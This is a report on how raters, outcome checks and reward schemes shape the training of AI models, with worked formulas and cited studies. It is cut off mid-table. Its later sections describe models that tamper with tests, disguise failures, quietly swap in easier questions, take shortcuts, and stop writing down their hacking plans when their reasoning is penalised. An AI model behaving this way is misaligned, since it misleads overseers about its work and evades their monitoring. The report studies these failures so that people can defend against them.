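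Most of the conflict goes away if the supervisor publishes the criteria but hides the rater's opinion of the particular conclusion. Ana's instructions can publicly require good evidence for health claims, as long as the model can't work out that she takes the supplement. Hiding raters' opinions doesn't help when the published standard itself settles the conclusion, for instance by requiring the model to refuse a certain request, because raters who follow the standard will all want the same answer.

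Published criteria can still contain a shared bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for them. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model on each rubric, and on a counterpart that favoured the opposite value. The model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time after training on the original rubrics and 36.9% after training on the counterparts. The gap was 0.3 percentage points after ten training steps and was still growing when training stopped at 1,000.

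This effect is small, and the values were chosen to produce an effect. Another 20 values, picked at random, had effects in both directions. But every judge who follows such a rubric will have the same bias, so using a mix of judges won't remove it. Publishing the rubric at least gives outsiders a chance to object to the line about corrections. On balance, hiding the criteria seems unwise, since the model will learn much of their content from its scores anyway.

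A harder objection is that the split treats every departure from the average as an error. That makes sense for questions about colds and vitamins. But if the question is whether a dying patient should accept another round of treatment, Ana might favour a longer life and Ben a more comfortable one, and neither has made a mistake. Averaging their scores would train the model to give the answer more raters prefer, and that answer would be counted as sound.

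Kohli's data show that majority labels can hide disagreement even on questions about language. The 100 people often split over whether one sentence followed from another, and he acknowledges that the majority label may then be only the most common view. Disagreement within the model panel predicted these splits poorly, with a correlation of only 0.30.

For questions of value, the supervisor could keep the raters' verdicts on the conclusion separate and ask the panel to agree only on the reasoning, meaning whether the facts are right and whether the answer deals fairly with the considerations on each side. The grading scheme that Bhattacharjee and colleagues use already gives religious and value-based claims their own label instead of marking them valid or invalid. Someone still has to decide which questions count as questions of value. A rater who wants to protect a factual error could call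 it a matter of values, and a supervisor who wants uniform answers could treat a matter of values as factual.

### What each rating costs

Assigning raters at random costs no more per answer than using a fixed rater, apart from the cost of recruiting a varied pool. A panel multiplies the cost per answer by the number of raters. Wen and colleagues allowed ten minutes to judge a program, so each rating would cost $5 at an assumed $30 an hour. The table also assumes that half of the variance in a rater's error is shared with other raters.

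| Raters per program | Cost per program | Error variance left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | 100% |
| 3 | $15 | 67% |
| 9 | $45 | 56% |

For training a reward model, $15 is probably better spent on three programs with one randomly chosen rater each than on one program with three raters. The raters' personal biases can still average out over the whole dataset, and the reward model is trained on more programs. A panel makes more sense when each individual verdict matters, as in a test set that the developer will use for years.

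The reward models in an ensemble can all learn from the same human ratings, but each model must score every new answer. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less computation. The models can share most of their network and differ only in the last layer, or the developer can average their parameters into one model. According to the work it reviews, small add-on modules called LoRA protect better against reward hacking than separate last layers do.

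Each model judge adds a call for every answer. Kohli's first five judges were worth 1.96 independent votes, and the other four increased the number of calls by 80% but added only about 0.2 of a vote. The survey of reward models by Liu and colleagues suggests saving money with light or staged checks when there are many answers to score. A supervisor might use two cheap judges and call in a larger panel when they disagree. But the cheap judges would agree on answers like the one with the impressive studies, so the larger panel would never see those answers.

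## Giving raters the motive and the means to judge accuracy

A panel won't reject the answer that cites five impressive studies if none of its members looks them up. Raters need a reason to check the studies, and enough time, knowledge and access to determine what they found.

These two needs multiply. Suppose a rater checks an answer with probability c, and a check exposes the flaw in a persuasive wrong answer with probability k. In the earlier example, raters approved the unsound answer 80% of the time and the sound one 60% of the time. If they now reject any answer in which they find a flaw, the approval gap becomes

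d = 0.8 × (1 − ck) − 0.6

If a rater checks every answer but finds only 20% of the flaws, d is still 0.04. If she checks only 20% of answers but finds 80% of the flaws in those, d is still 0.07. If she checks 80% of answers and finds 80% of the flaws in those, d falls to −0.31. In the idealised account from Shapira and colleagues, with β at 10, training would then cut the wrong answer from 10% of the model's outputs to about 0.5%. The model now scores better by saying that the evidence is weak than by citing studies that don't support the claim.

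### When accountable raters are accurate

Managers who review their staff have a similar choice between judging carefully and giving a score that nobody will question. In *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance Ratings* (Mero and Motowidlo, 1995), 247 undergraduates played a manager in two sessions over two weeks. They worked through an in-tray and watched videos of four subordinates. The researchers set each subordinate's true performance by varying the proportion of good and bad episodes. Students who had to justify their ratings in writing to the experimenter were more accurate.

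*Effects of Dual Accountability and Purpose of Appraisal on Accuracy* (Fredholm, 1998) reports that accountable students in this experiment paid closer attention and took more and better notes. Some students also heard that earlier ratings had been too low, too high to tell people apart, or unfair to women. Accountable students who heard none of these criticisms were the most accurate. Among students who heard that ratings had been too low, those who were accountable gave higher ratings than those who were not. The criticism about women had no such effect, perhaps because students would have found it hard to justify raising only the women's scores. An AI company that tells its annotators last month's scores were too harsh may likewise get higher scores and good notes to defend them.

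Fredholm also reviews several experiments that reproduce the leniency of managers who answer to the employees they rate. In one, raters were lenient only when the person they rated had performed badly. Raters may know what the person wants without a meeting. In *Effects of Sex on Raters' Accountability* (2003), 130 students gave higher ratings after seeing that the person had a high opinion of their own work.

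Fredholm's own experiment tested a second audience as a remedy. Students rated a teaching assistant's lecture and expected to meet the assistant afterwards. The more they also had to answer to a faculty member, the closer the overall level of their ratings came to that of 12 graduate students who served as experts. They also remembered more accurately what the assistant had done.

But a second audience with a known opinion can replace one bias with another. *The social context of accountability* describes an experiment in which 191 participants rated an interviewer. Accountable raters who learned that a supervisor had rated the interviewer negatively gave lower and less accurate ratings. Without that information, accountability didn't produce the expected improvement. Fredholm, apparently discussing the same experiment, suspects that the pressure was too weak because the participants answered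 to an instructor with a class of 1,200.

In *Accountability and accuracy in subordinates' ratings of their supervisors' performance*, Doyle and Goffin (2018) found that employees tended to rate their bosses more accurately when the boss would know who gave the rating, or when they had to answer to an outside consultant, than when they rated anonymously, though not all the results were statistically significant. This complicates the case against having raters face the person they rate. Doyle's related thesis, *Subordinate Ratings of Supervisor Performance*, distinguishes "appeasement-accountability" from "accuracy-accountability". The distinction helps explain why the studies disagree, because the same meeting could encourage appeasement or accuracy, depending on which the rater expects the other person to reward.

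A supervisor can't rely on raters to say which kind of accountability they are under. In the simulated advertising meetings described in *Do the Right Thing*, accountability made people more confident in their predictions whether or not the predictions were accurate.

### Known answers and pay for being right

People who rate AI answers rarely have to explain their ratings, but a supervisor can hold them accountable for accuracy by mixing in questions with known answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model a company that can check only a limited number of an annotator's judgments and pays a bonus if the estimated quality passes a statistical test. They conclude that the known-answer questions should have highly certain answers and look like the other questions. In their experiments on preference data, questions chosen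 this way revealed annotators' behaviour better than traditional attention checks.

A bonus for accuracy separates careful annotators from guessers much better when it depends on more questions. Suppose annotators choose between two answers and earn the bonus for getting at least 14 out of 20 known questions right. Someone who guesses will earn it 6% of the time, and someone who is right 80% of the time will earn it 91% of the time. If they instead need at least four out of five, the figures are 19% and 74%.

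Questions with known answers can expose careless raters without reducing approval of persuasive errors. If the wrong answers in the set are all clumsy, a rater can earn every bonus and still approve the impressive studies. The set is more likely to have this flaw because the supervisor must be certain of the answers, and the questions that are easiest to be certain about are often the easiest to judge. A better set would include persuasive errors, such as the second cinema program, that the supervisor has confirmed by slower means.

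Fredholm describes an experiment by Salvemini, Reilly and Smither in which paying people for accurate performance ratings made the ratings less biased and more accurate. Those raters knew their ratings would have no consequences for anyone, so they had little reason to distort them. Pay for accuracy has not been enough when people rate AI answers. The raters in the study by Wen and colleagues earned more for correct verdicts and still accepted almost half of the trained model's wrong programs. That study had no comparison group on flat pay, so the bonus may have helped somewhat. But pay mainly raises c in the formula, and these raters were already running tests.

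### Time, practice and expertise

Giving raters more time may not raise k. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on questions about facts, deception, unsafe actions by AI agents and other topics. Much longer completion times did not consistently go with higher accuracy. This comparison is observational, and raters may have been slow because a question was hard or because an assistant gave them more to read. The result is still a reason to test whether a longer time limit helps before paying for it.

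Practice looks more promising. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, all then at Google DeepMind, asked crowdworkers to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, using online research. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time in the first round. In a later round, more practised raters from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time without assistance. The researchers didn't assign practice at random, so other changes in the pool may have contributed. According to Fredholm, training that gives raters common standards and examples of behaviour has also made performance reviews more accurate, though not necessarily at distinguishing one employee's performance from another's.

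Experts also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, in which researchers had planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If raters with those two rates checked every answer in the earlier example, d would fall from 0.2 to −0.09. They would have to check at least 68% of answers to bring d to zero. A trained model's errors would probably be harder to spot than planted ones.

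The same experts also gave their own ratings of the videos, and they seldom revised them after seeing the AI's. They changed 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. Leaving a correct rating alone is sensible, but a supervisor who collects only the final ratings may then never learn that an expert noticed the AI's mistake. It would be better to record objections separately.

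### Sources and tests

Jain and colleagues also tested which information from an AI fact-checker helps people most. The checker split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this output. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the checker's confidence was 62% or lower.

Unaided raters judged 69.3% of these sentences correctly, and raters who saw only the search results and quotations judged 73.3% correctly. Where the checker's own verdict was right, the quotations raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with them and 61.5% without, a difference that could easily be chance. (These figures combine two mistakes, accepting an inaccurate sentence and rejecting an accurate one, so the drop in approval of wrong sentences could be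 larger or smaller.)

In the later round with more practised raters, search results and quotations no longer made a measurable difference. Sources seem to help people who don't yet know how to find them. A supervisor who tests an assistant only on beginners may therefore keep using it after it has stopped helping.

For programs, the equivalent of a source is the ability to run the code. The programmers in the study by Wen and colleagues could run code, but the cinema program shows why that may not help much. Only four of the 2,187 possible queues of seven customers expose its mistake. A rater who tried 100 queues at random would have about a 17% chance of finding one. A short script that tries every way of giving change could check all 2,187 almost instantly and would find all four. Raters therefore need help finding the revealing tests as well as somewhere to run code.

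### Critiques, confident tone and length

A model can also write a critique or do part of the checking. Jain and colleagues describe the results for critiques as mixed. CriticGPT, a model built to find bugs, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. Critics that find more of the real problems also tend to invent more false ones. When Jain and colleagues showed raters two opposing arguments from their fact-checker, the raters weren't misled, but they were no more accurate than unaided raters.

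Shi and colleagues tested two other kinds of help. In the first, Claude Sonnet gave raters up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the second, Gemini divided the question into subtasks and filled in those it was confident about. The table shows the majority verdict of three raters, without help and then with it.

| | Candidate answers | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|
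| Right on all questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Right when the model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Wrong about detailed unsafe plans | 10.3% → 18.8% | 10.3% → 15.1% |

Most of the harm doesn't show in the top row, because assisted raters did better where the model was already right and much worse where it needed correcting. Offering alternatives didn't prevent this. On a set of questions about deception, when the model's favourite answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. When the work was divided into subtasks, Gemini often left nothing for the rater to do. On questions about different cultures, it filled in 96% of the subtasks itself. Like the other comparisons in that study, these are observational, but the pattern matches what Jain and colleagues found in separate groups of raters.

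In their study, raters who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict were right 84 to 86% of the time when the checker was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing a confidence score may have a similar effect. A verdict with a score misled raters even when they saw no reasoning, while a verdict alone had no significant effect. The evidence for the score's effect is fairly weak (p = 0.042), but any effect is striking given that no score on these sentences was above 62%, and a wrong answer that sounds certain might well do more harm.

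Adding the reasoning made the output longer as well as more persuasive, so this experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of content. But errors are also more likely to go unchecked in longer answers when raters' time is limited. Raters with search results and quotations checked about 15 sentences an hour, or one every four minutes, so in ten minutes they can check two properly. If an answer has one false sentence and they choose two to check at random, they will reach the false one 40% of the time in a five-sentence answer and 10% of the time in a twenty-sentence one. A supervisor who allows ten minutes for every answer therefore rewards length, even if raters don't prefer long answers.

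### Work beyond the rater's competence

Giving raters better tools may not help when the work is too hard for them. A bonus won't teach a crowdworker enough mathematics to check a research proof, and it is hard for a rater to overrule an assistant that knows more than they do.

But people can improve accuracy even when a model is better overall. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, against 80.6% for a majority of unaided raters. On the 280 sentences where the checker was unsure, it was right 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%. Using the raters' verdicts on just those sentences raised total accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% when the raters were given search results and quotations. These figures probably overstate the gain slightly, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off for "unsure" using the same sentences they tested it on.

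Shi and colleagues found much more room for improvement but couldn't use it. On 12.7% of questions, unaided raters were right and Sonnet was wrong, so always knowing which to trust would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. They tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and raters. Even with the best rule for each, chosen with hindsight, the result was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than always using the better of the two sources.

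Using the model's confidence to choose which answers people check has a further weakness when training rewards approval. People see only the answers the model is unsure about, so they never see its confident errors, which most need an independent check.

A more promising response is to give raters something smaller to check. Someone who couldn't write the cinema program can still use coins on a table to trace one queue of seven customers where it fails. Shi and colleagues suggest using AI to produce such evidence, tests or subtasks, although they found that subtasks don't help if the model has already filled them in. They also note that their results don't establish what would happen with superhuman systems.

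Some questions can't be broken down in this way. Judging whether a twenty-year business strategy is wise may require experience that the rater lacks, and there may be no single step that settles it. The objection seems right for such questions. A supervisor can let raters say that they can't assess an answer, as Jain and colleagues did, and leave those answers out of the reward instead of counting a guess as approval.

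### What a judgment costs

Shi and colleagues advertised $15 for a session of about an hour. The table applies that rate to the speeds Jain and colleagues report, and uses the earlier assumption of $30 an hour for programmers. The expert's time and pay are also assumptions.

| Judgment | Per hour | Cost each |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence, unaided crowdworker | 25.2 | $0.60 |
| Harder sentence, with search results and quotations | 14.8 | $1.01 |
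| Program, programmer with ten minutes | 6 | $5 |
| Specialist answer, expert at $100 an hour with 30 minutes | 2 | $50 |

Known-answer questions are cheap by comparison. If they make up a tenth of the work, each useful judgment costs 11% more, plus the bonus and the cost of establishing the answers. The supervisor can reuse the questions until raters start to recognise them.

Sending people only the uncertain cases saves much more. In the study by Jain and colleagues, about five or six unaided ratings for every sentence would cost around $3.30 a sentence and give 80.6% accuracy. Six assisted ratings for only the 280 uncertain sentences would cost about $0.90 a sentence when averaged over all 1,918, and the combined system was right 91.3% of the time. The $0.90 excludes the cost of running the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence to produce its verdict and confidence score.

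## Checking a sample of answers against outcomes

A rater who can't find the flaw in a persuasive answer will keep rewarding it, however carefully she works. For some questions, though, a supervisor can eventually learn the right answer without relying on anyone's opinion of the argument. For example, the supervisor can see whether the borrower repays the loan, or whether the program gives every customer change without getting stuck. Finding out is often slow or expensive, so the supervisor may do it only for a random sample of answers and leave the rest to raters. A *spot check* means scoring an answer against the actual outcome.

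### How many answers to check

Suppose each approval earns one point, and raters approve the sound answer at rate a and the persuasive unsound one at rate a + d. The supervisor checks a share p of the answers. A checked answer earns R points if it is right and loses L points if it is wrong, in place of the rater's score. Sound reasoning leads to a right answer with probability s, and persuasive unsound reasoning with probability u. The average scores are then:

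- sound: (1 − p)a + p[sR − (1 − s)L]
- unsound: (1 − p)(a + d) + p[uR − (1 − u)L]

Subtracting the second from the first gives

p(s − u)(R + L) − (1 − p)d

The first term is what unsound reasoning loses by being wrong more often, and the second is what it gains from raters. Sound reasoning scores higher when

p > d / (d + (s − u)(R + L))

Checks are less effective when unsound reasoning is right more often, so the supervisor needs more of them. With d = 0.2, as in the earlier examples, and R = L = 1, the threshold is 0.2/2.2, or about 9% of answers, if sound reasoning is always right and unsound reasoning is always wrong. If sound reasoning is right 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 60% of the time, the threshold rises to 0.2/0.8, or 25%. If sound reasoning stays at 90% and unsound reasoning is right 80% of the time, the supervisor has to check half of the answers. At 90% for both, no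 amount of checking is enough, because outcomes no longer favor sound reasoning.

Checking fewer answers than this still helps. In Shapira and colleagues' idealised account, with β at 10, training without checks raised the unsound answer's share of the model's outputs from 10% to 45%. With s = 0.9 and u = 0.6, checking 10% of answers would limit that share to 27%, and checking 50% would cut it to 1.5%.

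The supervisor can also increase R and L. Setting both to 5 lowers the 25% threshold to about 6%. But a few large scores make training noisier than many small ones, because an answer's reward then depends heavily on whether the supervisor happened to check it.

The formula assumes that the model can't predict which answers the supervisor will check. If she checks all the arithmetic and nothing else, the model can learn to reason soundly about arithmetic and persuasively about everything else. Drawing the sample after the model has answered takes no extra work, but it doesn't help if the supervisor always excludes some kinds of question.

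### People judged on results

Psychologists distinguish *outcome accountability*, being judged on how a decision turned out, from *process accountability*, being judged on how one reached it. Process accountability has had better results in most experiments, according to the psychologist Janina Hoffmann.

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) ran one of the best-known comparisons. *Effects of process vs. outcome accountability, responsibility, and identifiability on solution quality* (Potter, 1998) reports that their participants read background information about a person, only some of it predictive, and estimated the probability that the person held a particular attitude. One group expected an interview about how and why they had used the information. Another expected feedback on their accuracy, with a prize for the top five performers. A third group answered anonymously.

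The people who expected an interview gave probabilities closest to the true frequencies, but they also tended to use the irrelevant information, much like the participants who drew conclusions from Robert's tennis. Outcome accountability made people's estimates vary more without making them more accurate, and Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suspected that stress was the cause.

The prize could be another reason. If only the top five win anything, sensible estimates that resemble everyone else's are unlikely to win, so people may do better by gambling on extreme ones. Patil and colleagues point out that, in this experiment and several like it, people judged on process were promised a conversation, while people judged on outcomes were offered only money. The first group may have felt that the researchers took them more seriously.

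The type of task also matters. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three studies in which people combined several cues into one judgment. Process accountability consistently led to better judgments than outcome accountability on relatively simple tasks, but this advantage didn't extend to complex tasks, in which the meaning of one cue depends on the others. A loan officer's task would be simple if a high salary added the same number of points whatever else was in the file, and complex if a large debt mattered much more when the applicant's income was irregular.

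Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, again including Tetlock, ran a far longer test, reported in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017). Over ten months, 1,850 volunteers forecast world events in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They answered as many as 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by June 2015. All of them had the same forecasting training. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be judged on accuracy, on process, or on both equally.

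Half of the process score was based on behaviours that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years of the tournament, such as updating forecasts often and including links in the written justifications. Forecasters knew roughly how this half worked, but not which behaviours counted. For the other half, about 11 trained forecasters rated each justification on how useful it was and how well it applied the training.

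The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A forecaster who gives 75% to an event that happens scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5.

| Judged on | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings of a justification that led the reader to revise a forecast |
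|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The people judged on process wrote the most persuasive reasons and made the least accurate forecasts. Across all three groups, 85% of revisions moved the reader's forecast in the right direction. The average improvement per revision was the same for each group, so the more persuasive reasons weren't more informative.

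Individual forecasters judged on accuracy did about as well on early questions as those judged on process, but better on later ones. Those judged on both matched the accuracy group throughout. The most likely explanation is that people learned from their results, which the participants in a single laboratory session had no chance to do.

The feedback may explain part of the difference. Accuracy scores arrived about three times a month and process scores only once a month, although everyone could see how their questions had turned out. Chang and colleagues also accept that better guidelines might have changed the result. They had good reason to expect their guidelines to work, because forecasters who reported using them were more accurate in every group.

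Chang and colleagues also compared an unaccountable group, which scored 0.411, with people judged on accuracy, who scored 0.282. This comparison is weaker evidence because people weren't randomly assigned to the unaccountable group.

Training a model resembles the tournament more than the laboratory session because the model gets repeated feedback. But training could still reproduce the problem with the prize if a developer rewards only the best few of many answers.

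### Right answers reached by shortcuts

Checking an answer against the outcome doesn't show whether it came from a good derivation or a lucky guess, so the check's value depends on how often guesses succeed. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of up to three models judged whether each solution had replaced the essential step with a shortcut, such as recalling a formula that needed to be derived or extending a pattern from a few cases. The panel wasn't told whether the final answer was right.

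GPT-4.1 reached 44.1% of its right answers by shortcuts, the highest share of any model, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest, at 8.2%. Shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of solutions on textbook problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions.

Ren and colleagues had experts label 300 solutions, and the panel agreed with the experts about 75% of the time. It missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts found and wrongly flagged 17% of the other solutions. The researchers therefore treat their figures as lower bounds.

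Their results also allow a rough estimate of how often answers were right with and without a shortcut:

| Model | Right without a shortcut | Right with a shortcut | Share of answers to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 47% | 26% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42% | 21% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 46% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 43% | No share is enough |

*The last column applies the formula with d = 0.2 and R = L = 1.*

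These percentages are unsuitable as targets. A solution without a shortcut can still contain an ordinary mistake, so the first column probably understates how often sound reasoning is right. The panel's errors also make the two columns look more alike than they are. But models took more shortcuts on harder problems, which makes shortcuts look less successful than they would if both columns covered the same problems. Still, the table suggests that u can come close to s on questions at the limit of a model's ability.

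Some of these shortcuts are also sound by the definition used here. In one problem, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried runs of nearby primes until one had the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one set of prime factors, so multiplying the primes proves that the answer is correct. A supervisor who just wants reliable answers therefore has no reason to object to the shortcut, though an examiner in number theory might.

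Other cases are harder to defend, such as one in which a model wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing a candidate and checking it.

The study tested finished models, so it can't show that rewards for right answers taught them to take shortcuts. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) explain in *VeriGate* that this could happen because training on outcomes alone gives every word of a correct solution the same credit, which reinforces faulty steps along with good ones. But Ren and colleagues found that newer GPT and Gemini models took fewer shortcuts and were more accurate. Claude Opus followed the same trend until version 4.8, which took more shortcuts than 4.7 and was less accurate. Recent training as a whole therefore hasn't made shortcuts steadily more common, whatever the effect of outcome rewards alone.

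### Paying for reasoning only when the result passes

A supervisor can score the reasoning as well and let the outcome decide whether that score counts. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, did this for programming with the reward

reward = format + outcome + (outcome × reasoning score)

The format term is 1 if the response has the required layout. The outcome is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. A reward model scores the reasoning between 0 and 1, and this score counts only if the program passes every test.

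Suppose one way of working produces polished reasoning that scores 0.95 but programs that pass only 30% of the time, while another produces plainer reasoning that scores 0.5 and programs that pass 60% of the time. Both receive the format point, so we can leave it out. Adding the reasoning score to the pass rate would favour the polished reasoning by 1.25 to 1.10. If the reasoning score counts only when the program passes, the plainer reasoning comes out ahead by 0.90 to about 0.59.

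A model with seven billion parameters averaged 50.4% on a set of programming tests before training with a reasoning reward and 58.5% after it. The same model trained only on outcomes and format reached 54.9%. In one example, the outcome-trained model did not account for negative numbers when checking for perfect squares, so its program passed the basic tests but failed the extended ones. The model trained with the reasoning reward accounted for negative inputs from the start.

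The gain is encouraging because the reward model was fairly weak at judging reasoning. On 219 pairs of better and worse reasoning, it picked the better one 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its scores may have been useful mainly because they could separate programs that had all passed, which a pass-or-fail test can't do.

The condition still doesn't remove the approval gap. Suppose sound reasoning passes 90% of the time and scores 0.6, and persuasive unsound reasoning scores 0.8. If the unsound reasoning passes 60% of the time, sound reasoning earns more on average, 1.44 to 1.08. If it passes 85% of the time, unsound reasoning earns more, 1.53 to 1.44, even though outcomes alone would slightly favour sound reasoning. So when shortcuts often succeed, a reasoning score from a judge who prefers them can be worse than no reasoning score.

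Agrawal and colleagues use almost the opposite condition. Their training algorithm compares several answers to the same problem, and it learns nothing from the outcomes if all of them fail. When they tested a small model on a standard set of mathematics problems, every answer failed on 45.6% of them. They score the reasoning only when every answer fails, and use the outcomes when some pass and others fail. They report that average accuracy rose by about 20% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 12% for one with seven billion.

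Both schemes prevent the reasoning score from overriding a known outcome. But the scheme from Agrawal and colleagues relies on the reasoning score for problems that the model can't yet solve, and they found that such scores matched correctness less well on harder problem sets. Their scheme compares answers only with one another, so a model can't gain by inflating all its scores equally, but it could still gain from a faulty step that looks better than the alternatives.

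A third option is to reward the reasoning early in training and then stop. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested this on a model that edits videos. With a constant reward for good working habits, the model kept gathering evidence and ran out of room before delivering a result in 44.1% of its attempts, compared with 0.3% with outcome rewards alone. Phasing out the reward for working habits fixed most of this. The model then roughly matched outcome-only training on three kinds of task. On a fourth, it gained 0.141 over the untrained model, compared with 0.050 for outcome-only training.

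These schemes check every answer against an outcome, which takes little effort when a computer can run the tests. If the supervisor can check only a sample, she can withhold the reward for reasoning in that sample when the answer is wrong, but she will still approve persuasive errors in the rest.

### Late and missing outcomes

A bank may wait years to find out whether a mortgage was a good decision, and by then the loan officer may have changed jobs. It could instead check for missed payments in the first six months, but many bad loans still look fine at that point, so u rises and the bank has to check more loans. A developer could also ask a model to forecast events that have already happened. The results are immediate, but the test works only if the model hasn't read about the events in training, which limits the choice of questions.

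If the officer rejects an application, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid, so she can keep a good record by turning down everyone who looks slightly doubtful. To judge her rejections, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of the applicants she rejected and accept the losses.

For questions that have no automatic check, the supervisor can use a slow expert verdict as the outcome. If an expert's judgment costs $50, as assumed earlier, checking 9% of answers adds $4.50 to the average cost of an answer, and checking 25% adds $12.50. But an expert's verdict is still a form of approval, and the expert may share the raters' bias.

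It's unclear how much checks on one kind of question improve reasoning on another, particularly in a reward-seeking model that can distinguish questions whose answers can be checked against outcomes.

### Luck

Patil and colleagues describe the common objection that judging people on results rewards the lucky and punishes the unlucky. An auditor may be right to investigate a suspicious invoice even if it turns out to be genuine. If her manager sees only that she went over budget and found nothing, she may look less carefully next time.

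The objection is strongest when there are few checks. Someone whose reasoning is right 60% of the time will get at least eight out of ten checked answers right about 17% of the time. Someone whose reasoning is right 90% of the time will get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time. A supervisor who promotes or dismisses people on ten results will make some bad mistakes. In model training, luck largely averages out over thousands of answers, provided it doesn't favour one kind of reasoning.

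Errors in recording the outcomes increase the share of answers the supervisor has to check. If the record is wrong with probability e, whether the answer was right or wrong, the difference between s and u shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. With s = 0.9 and u = 0.6, an error rate of 10% raises the share to check from 25% to 29%, and an error rate of 25% raises it to 40%. The supervisor can respond by paying for more checks or for better records.

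Asking for probabilities also helps. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance does best on average by saying 70%. If the event doesn't happen, that forecaster is penalized much less than one who said 100%. This works only for questions with clearly defined outcomes, and someone has to write those questions in advance.

### Easy questions and tampering

People judged on accuracy can improve their record by avoiding hard questions. Forecasters in the tournament could choose which questions to answer, so Chang and colleagues adjusted individual scores for difficulty and compared groups' average forecasts on the same set of questions. A supervisor can similarly compare each answer with others to the same question, but she must then collect several answers to every question she checks.

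A model in training usually can't choose its questions, but it may be able to decline them. If declining scores zero, guessing on a checked question has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds L / (R + L). This threshold is 50% when R = L = 1, and 75% when R = 0.5 and L = 1.5. The share of answers to check is the same in both cases, because the formula for p depends only on R + L.

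A model discouraged from guessing may decline questions it could have answered. When Ren and colleagues told three models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to decline, the strictest instructions cut shortcuts from 22.3% to 6.9% of solutions and raised refusals from zero to 22.5%. The share of solutions that were both right and free of shortcuts also fell, from 34.7% to 31.3%.

A model can also replace the question with an easier one without disclosing the change. Ren and colleagues found solutions that dropped one of the problem's conditions. An outcome check catches this only if the easier question has a different answer.

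Tampering is worse because it makes failures look like successes. A loan officer judged on defaults can extend a failing loan so it doesn't count as a default this year. A model judged by tests might edit the tests or obtain the expected answers, as in the case from Anthropic's system card.

Suppose a model that uses unsound reasoning is right 60% of the time but can disguise half of its failures. It then appears to be right 80% of the time, and the share of answers to check rises from 25% to 50%. If it can disguise all of its failures, checking more answers achieves nothing, and the money is better spent on protecting the outcome measure. The bank can have another department record the defaults, and a developer can run hidden tests on a machine that the model can't reach. Both add staff or engineering costs, and someone still has to look for ways around these protections.

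## Keeping the chain of thought out of the training reward

A model about to tamper with its tests will often write down the plan first. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models often wrote "Let's hack" in their chain of thought. A supervisor who reads the reasoning can therefore catch tampering that doesn't show in the test results. But if training penalises reasoning that looks bad, the model may keep tampering but stop writing down its plans.

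One response is to keep the reasoning out of the reward. During training, the rater, reward model or test program receives the question and the final answer or action, but not the chain of thought, so the model isn't rewarded for making its reasoning look good. The reasoning can still be monitored. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes an automated system that reads it and flags suspicious behaviour, which the developer can then block or review. This keeps the reasoning out of the reward as long as the developer does not use the monitor's verdicts as training scores.

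### The case for scoring the steps

Scoring the reasoning is attractive because it shows the model where it went wrong. Uesato and colleagues compared step-level and answer-level supervision on mathematical word problems in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues explored step-level feedback in 2023. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) reports that the 2022 study found that rewarding only final answers needed few labels but often produced "flaky" reasoning, while supervising the steps substantially reduced reasoning errors.

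Palandye and colleagues ran their own comparison of rewards, using a very small model (half a billion parameters) and school mathematics problems with worked solutions. The step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the worked solution, with a penalty if the model wrote more than one and a half times as many steps as the solution. The answer reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They also tried three mixtures of the two rewards.

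| Reward | Right answers, 1,319 problems | Valid reasoning, 45 problems |
|---|---|---|
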